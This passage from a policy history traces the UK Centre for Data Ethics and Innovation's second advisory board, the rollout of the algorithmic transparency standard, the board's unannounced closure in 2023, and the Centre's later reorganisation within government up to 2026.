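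Members were expected to help with "raising the profile and building the credibility" of the Centre, and to promote it at outside events where appropriate, even though they did not control its work. The executive team ran the recruitment of new members and regularly reviewed the membership with the chair, partly to check that members were engaged enough. This gave the officials whom the board advised some influence over who sat on it, although the Secretary of State made the appointments. Members served for two years, with the option of a third year.

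Some of the changes made the board more open. The Centre now had to publish a summary of each formal board meeting and a register of members' interests, and to review the register every quarter. If the Secretary of State intervened in a dispute, they had to explain the decision to the board. Members could speak to the media in their own right if they made clear that their views were not necessarily the board's.

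### Whether a delivery team can also judge policy

There is a good case for keeping a delivery team inside government. If the Ministry of Defence wants help writing ethical principles for AI, it has to share unfinished plans, and it is more likely to share them with fellow civil servants than with an outside body that reports to Parliament. The government had also been slow to answer the first board's formal reviews, so ministers could reasonably argue that the Centre achieved more through projects than through reports. An Act would have added little to the project work.

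The decision also followed the order that many respondents had asked for in 2018, which was to review the Centre's functions before any legislation. DCMS reviewed the functions and then chose a set that did not need legislation.

Whittingdale showed that an expert committee was adequate for the Centre's new role, but he had chosen that role himself and did not explain why the country no longer needed the old one. The gaps in governance that the Centre was originally meant to find remained in 2021, and in 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life had asked for more work to find them.

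A team that carries out a policy is also badly placed to judge it. The Centre had helped to write the Ministry of Defence's principles, so it could not credibly assess whether they were strict enough. The same problem would arise with any transparency scheme it designed. medConfidential had made a similar argument about the ICO in its reply to the 2020 consultation. It wrote that DCMS had a "fundamental conflict of interest" in sponsoring the data regulator because the department existed partly to promote the use of data.

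As he left, Taylor wrote in his foreword to the two-year review that there was "no inherent contradiction" between ethics and innovation. He may be right, and a team that builds responsible systems is evidence for his view. But people who sincerely believe in both aims can still overlook faults in a system they built, or be reluctant to publish them.

A statutory footing would not have removed this conflict, which came from the Centre's role. An Act instructing the Centre to put government policy into practice would have made it harder to close but no more impartial in judging that policy. The lack of an Act did, however, make it easier for a minister to change the role. If an Act had set out a duty to monitor and advise, Whittingdale would have had to go back to Parliament before dropping that duty.

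Other bodies could still scrutinise the government's use of AI, including the ICO, parliamentary committees and research institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. How much the country lost depends on whether they could do the first board's work with less access to departments but more freedom to criticise them. Ministers could have divided the CDEI's work, leaving the delivery team in DCMS and giving monitoring and advice to a small separate body. Whittingdale did not discuss that option in his statement.

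## From advisory board to departmental unit, 2021 to 2026

The second board worked under the 2021 terms of reference and never had a permanent chair, although the government said in May 2021 that it was recruiting one. Edwina Dunn, a member of the first board, became interim chair after Roger Taylor left. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had spent three years as a director at Amazon, had replaced her by April 2022 and was still interim chair when the board closed.

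CDEI listed seven other members that April, none of whom had sat on the first board. Jack Clark had co-founded the AI company Anthropic, Rumman Chowdhury led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, and Martin Hosken was a chief technologist at the software company VMware. Marion Oswald and Mimi Zou specialised in law and technology, and Eddie Copeland ran an organisation that helps London boroughs work together on digital services. James Plunkett came from Citizens Advice, giving the board a member from a consumer charity, which the first board had lacked.

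### What the second board did

The board held its eighth and last formal meeting on 5 September 2023. According to the minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), staff reported on each programme and members commented. Members suggested contacts for the team working on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as their makers claim, and picked out courts and recruitment as promising subjects for a competition to reduce bias. They also warned that there was too much guidance in too many places, as the government had complained in 2021.

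Most of this was advice on how to carry out projects, as the 2021 terms intended. But members also questioned the government's priorities. Staff had moved to work on the AI Safety Summit, which the government was to host that November, and the board feared that the team working on algorithmic transparency would be short of staff. It also thought "AI safety" was ambiguous. Staff replied that for the summit "safety" meant long-term risks from the most advanced systems, which left out most of the tools the Centre had studied.

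According to the same minutes, the Centre's staff were leading work on the government's response to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Centre's job had changed considerably since 2020, when it was waiting for the government to respond to its own reports.

On 8 June 2022, the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee introduced the Centre as a body that advises the government. Felicity Burch, the civil servant who led the Centre, told the committee that it existed to help organisations "innovate with AI and data" in ways that deserved trust. Her examples included help with individual projects, such as data ethics work with Bristol City Council and Greater Manchester, and tools for the whole public sector.

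One MP asked how people could challenge an AI system's conclusions about them. Burch pointed to existing regulators, a forthcoming white paper and the Centre's guidance for recruiters. Asked whether public trust needed legislation, she said legislation could play an important role, alongside standards and audits. As a civil servant, she was giving evidence on behalf of ministers and could hardly have called for a law they had not proposed. Taylor, whom the committee had questioned in 2019, was an outside chair and had more freedom to call for one.

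### The transparency standard

The Centre's advice could influence government policy but could not bind it, as the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard shows. The Centre designed the standard with the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), the part of the Cabinet Office that set digital standards for departments. When the UK government launched it on 29 November 2021, it cited the bias review's call for a mandatory duty but did not require any public body to use the standard.

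The template has two levels of detail. The first covers what a tool does and why an organisation uses it, and the second covers how it works, the data behind it and how far humans oversee it. Burch told MPs that this design came from research with the public. People at first said they wanted all the information, but found detailed examples hard to understand. Organisations in the pilot reported that filling in the template helped them discuss risks internally, though some were unsure who was responsible for completing it.

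At the time, ministers were considering whether to make reporting compulsory. They had proposed it in their 2021 consultation on data protection, which closed ten days before the launch. The proposal never became a legal duty, and publication remained voluntary for more than two years.

Few organisations volunteered to publish records. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records on 8 May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, which implies about six in the standard's first two and a half years.

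On 6 February 2024, in its response to a consultation on its AI white paper, the Conservative government announced a requirement to publish records of algorithmic tools. The Labour government elected that July kept the requirement. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, sets out the detailed rules. They apply to government departments, and to arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. These organisations must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. This would include a system that scores benefit claims or a chatbot on a government website, but not an internal IT helpdesk chatbot.

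The requirement is cross-government policy and has no statutory force. Permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in each department, approved its scope, and ministers could withdraw it without going to Parliament. Its exemptions follow those in the Freedom of Information Act, but the policy has no equivalent of the Act's right to complain to the Information Commissioner about a refusal.

The government promotes compliance mainly through its control over spending. Joanna Davinson, who led CDDO, told MPs at the 2022 hearing that her office could use its control over digital spending to check projects against its standards. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments seeking approval for certain higher-risk spending must explain how they are meeting the requirement. A department that says it is not must give reasons, and officials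 will not automatically reject its request, but even this limited leverage is more than the Centre ever had of its own.

Adoption nevertheless rose quickly. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* gives the latest count as 125 records in April 2026. It also reports that departments met a target to publish, by the end of 2025, records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March that year. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies. It also relied on departments to find their own tools, so meeting it does not show how many they missed.

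The requirement probably explains most of the increase, because the template had existed for years but attracted few records. But officials also opened a new online repository and revised the template in early 2024, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) describes. The Centre's design work mattered too, because it gave ministers a tested template when they decided to require departments to use one.

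The requirement is still narrower than the duty the Centre had recommended. The bias review had examined policing and local government, but the government only recommends the standard to councils and police forces. In June 2026 the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed nine councils and two police organisations, while England alone has more than 300 councils. In UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the policy for central government but said there was "still a long way to go to improve public trust".

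### The closure of the board

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over the Centre from DCMS in early 2023. When the board met that September, its members knew it was their last meeting. John Whittingdale, who had announced the decision against a statutory footing two years earlier and was again a minister, came to thank them. Members told him they were worried about how DSIT would support the Centre's work alongside its competing priorities on AI. The minutes record that he thanked them for their feedback, but do not record an answer.

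The board closed on 9 September 2023, and the government made no public announcement. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, the first report of the closure, says officials changed the board's web page without alerting people who had subscribed to updates. The Centre published a farewell post 17 days after the closure.

Speaking under his own name, Lawrence told The Record that he had had "strong suspicions" that the board would close, but that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. Because he chaired the board, this is good evidence that the department did not consult the board about its future. In the farewell post, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), he and three other members praised the staff. Of the four, only Oswald mentioned the "disbanding" of the board, and she wrote that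 the transparency standard deserved to be more widely known and adopted.

The sharper criticism came from two people who spoke anonymously. A former senior official at the Centre told The Record that when it was founded, people assumed it would move out of government, either through an Act or as an arm's-length body. That fits what DCMS published in 2018. The official also said that by the time the Centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". This claim is harder to check. The government's late replies to the Centre's reviews support it, but ministers made the transparency standard compulsory for departments just five months after the board closed, so they had not lost interest in all of the Centre's work.

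A former board member, also anonymous, said members had learned of the closure at short notice in about August. The same person told Computer Weekly (*UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*) that there was "certainly an option for the board to continue", and that the Centre's staff had always taken account of the board's advice. The 2021 terms allowed members a third year, which supports the claim that the board could have continued. Computer Weekly also attributes some of the former official's remarks to a board member, which can make it seem that more board members complained than did.

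DSIT replied that members had served fixed terms, and that the Centre would now draw on "a broader group of expertise from across the Department", including former board members. The members' two-year terms had ended, so "sacked" is too strong a word, but this does not explain why DSIT neither extended their terms nor appointed successors. The government still used advisory boards elsewhere. That same month it named outside advisers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a £100 million team studying the risks of the most advanced models.

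### What a pool of experts lacks

The anonymous board member understood that officials would in future contact an expert from a pool when a project needed advice. A pool can cover more subjects than a board of eight, and a specialist in medical imaging may be more useful to a hospital project than a group of generalists.

But with a pool of experts, officials choose both the question and who answers it. The board met regularly and saw all of the Centre's programmes, so its members could raise concerns without being asked, as they did when they warned that work on transparency was losing staff to the summit. A specialist consulted only about medical imaging would probably not have known about the staff losses.

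The board was also easier for outsiders to check. Its members had come through the public appointments process, and the Centre had to publish their interests and a summary of each formal meeting. Anyone could read that members had raised their concerns with a minister. DSIT promised no comparable record of whom it consulted or what they said.

### Where the Centre's work went

On 6 February 2024, the day the government announced the transparency requirement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. It described the unit as a "directorate", an ordinary division of a department. The work continued much as before, though the new name dropped "ethics" and added "adoption".

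The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year. On 22 January 2025 it announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its staff and functions would be divided among three parts of DSIT. A minister confirmed the arrangement that October in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out which departments received DSIT's main responsibilities, but not where every team went.

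| Work | From January 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible use of AI and data in the public sector, the transparency standard, privacy-enhancing technologies | Government Digital Service, in DSIT | Government Digital Service, in a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, an annual £1 million award for AI | AI Opportunities Unit, in DSIT | Unit not named; AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office |
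| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team, in DSIT | Team not named |

The Government Digital Service, which runs shared digital services and sets standards for departments, confirms on its page that it now belongs to the new department. The transparency standard is therefore now in a department with the same name as the one that founded the Centre. However, the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for public-sector AI adoption, which overlaps with the Government Digital Service's work. The government has not said whether any of the staff who work on responsible AI moved too.

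A Responsible Data and AI team in the Government Digital Service took on much of the Centre's public sector role. It maintains the transparency standard and a guide to using AI in government. In *Building trust in data and AI* (Government Digital Service, 2025), the team announced a new version of the government's data ethics framework. The framework, which is guidance, now covers AI and comes with a tool that project teams use to assess themselves.

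### A new advisory panel

The Government Digital Service now has outside advisers of its own. According to the service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, the panel first met on 2 March 2026, almost two and a half years after the Centre's board closed. The chair is Jeni Tennison, a data governance specialist who runs the campaign group Connected by Data. The 14 other members include Lawrence and a policy lead from the Trades Union Congress.

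The panel has a weaker formal position than the old board. Its terms of reference, the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), call it an "informal stakeholder group". Officials invite its members, who serve for one year without pay and contribute an hour or two a month, whereas the old board's members were paid and worked up to three days a month. The panel's advice is not binding, and officials will review after a year whether it should continue.

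In other respects the panel has more scope. Its terms provide for "constructive challenge and scrutiny", allow it to examine government AI projects in detail and require a written report at the end of the year. It proposes its own work programme, subject to discussion with the minister and the senior official responsible. At its second meeting, in June, it spent significant time discussing the transparency of government AI tools and the role of the standard, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026).

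In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, Tennison (2026) described the panel as a pilot and "not a governance body", and said it could not give assurance that public bodies were using AI responsibly. She also promised that its final report would be independent. Under its terms, the panel reports to a DSIT minister, so the break-up of that department a month later left it unclear who would receive the report.

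### The promise to the AI Security Institute

Ministers later promised a statutory footing to another AI body, the AI Security Institute, and there is no sign that they had kept that promise by early December 2026. The institute, which tests the most advanced AI models for the government, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and has far more money and political attention than the Centre ever had. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the government told a Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with AI developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that a planned AI bill would also make it an arm's-length body. Instead, the July 2026 reorganisation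 moved it to the Cabinet Office. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called it "a brilliant part of the British state" and said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a lack of statutory powers for access to AI models among the gaps in the UK's approach.
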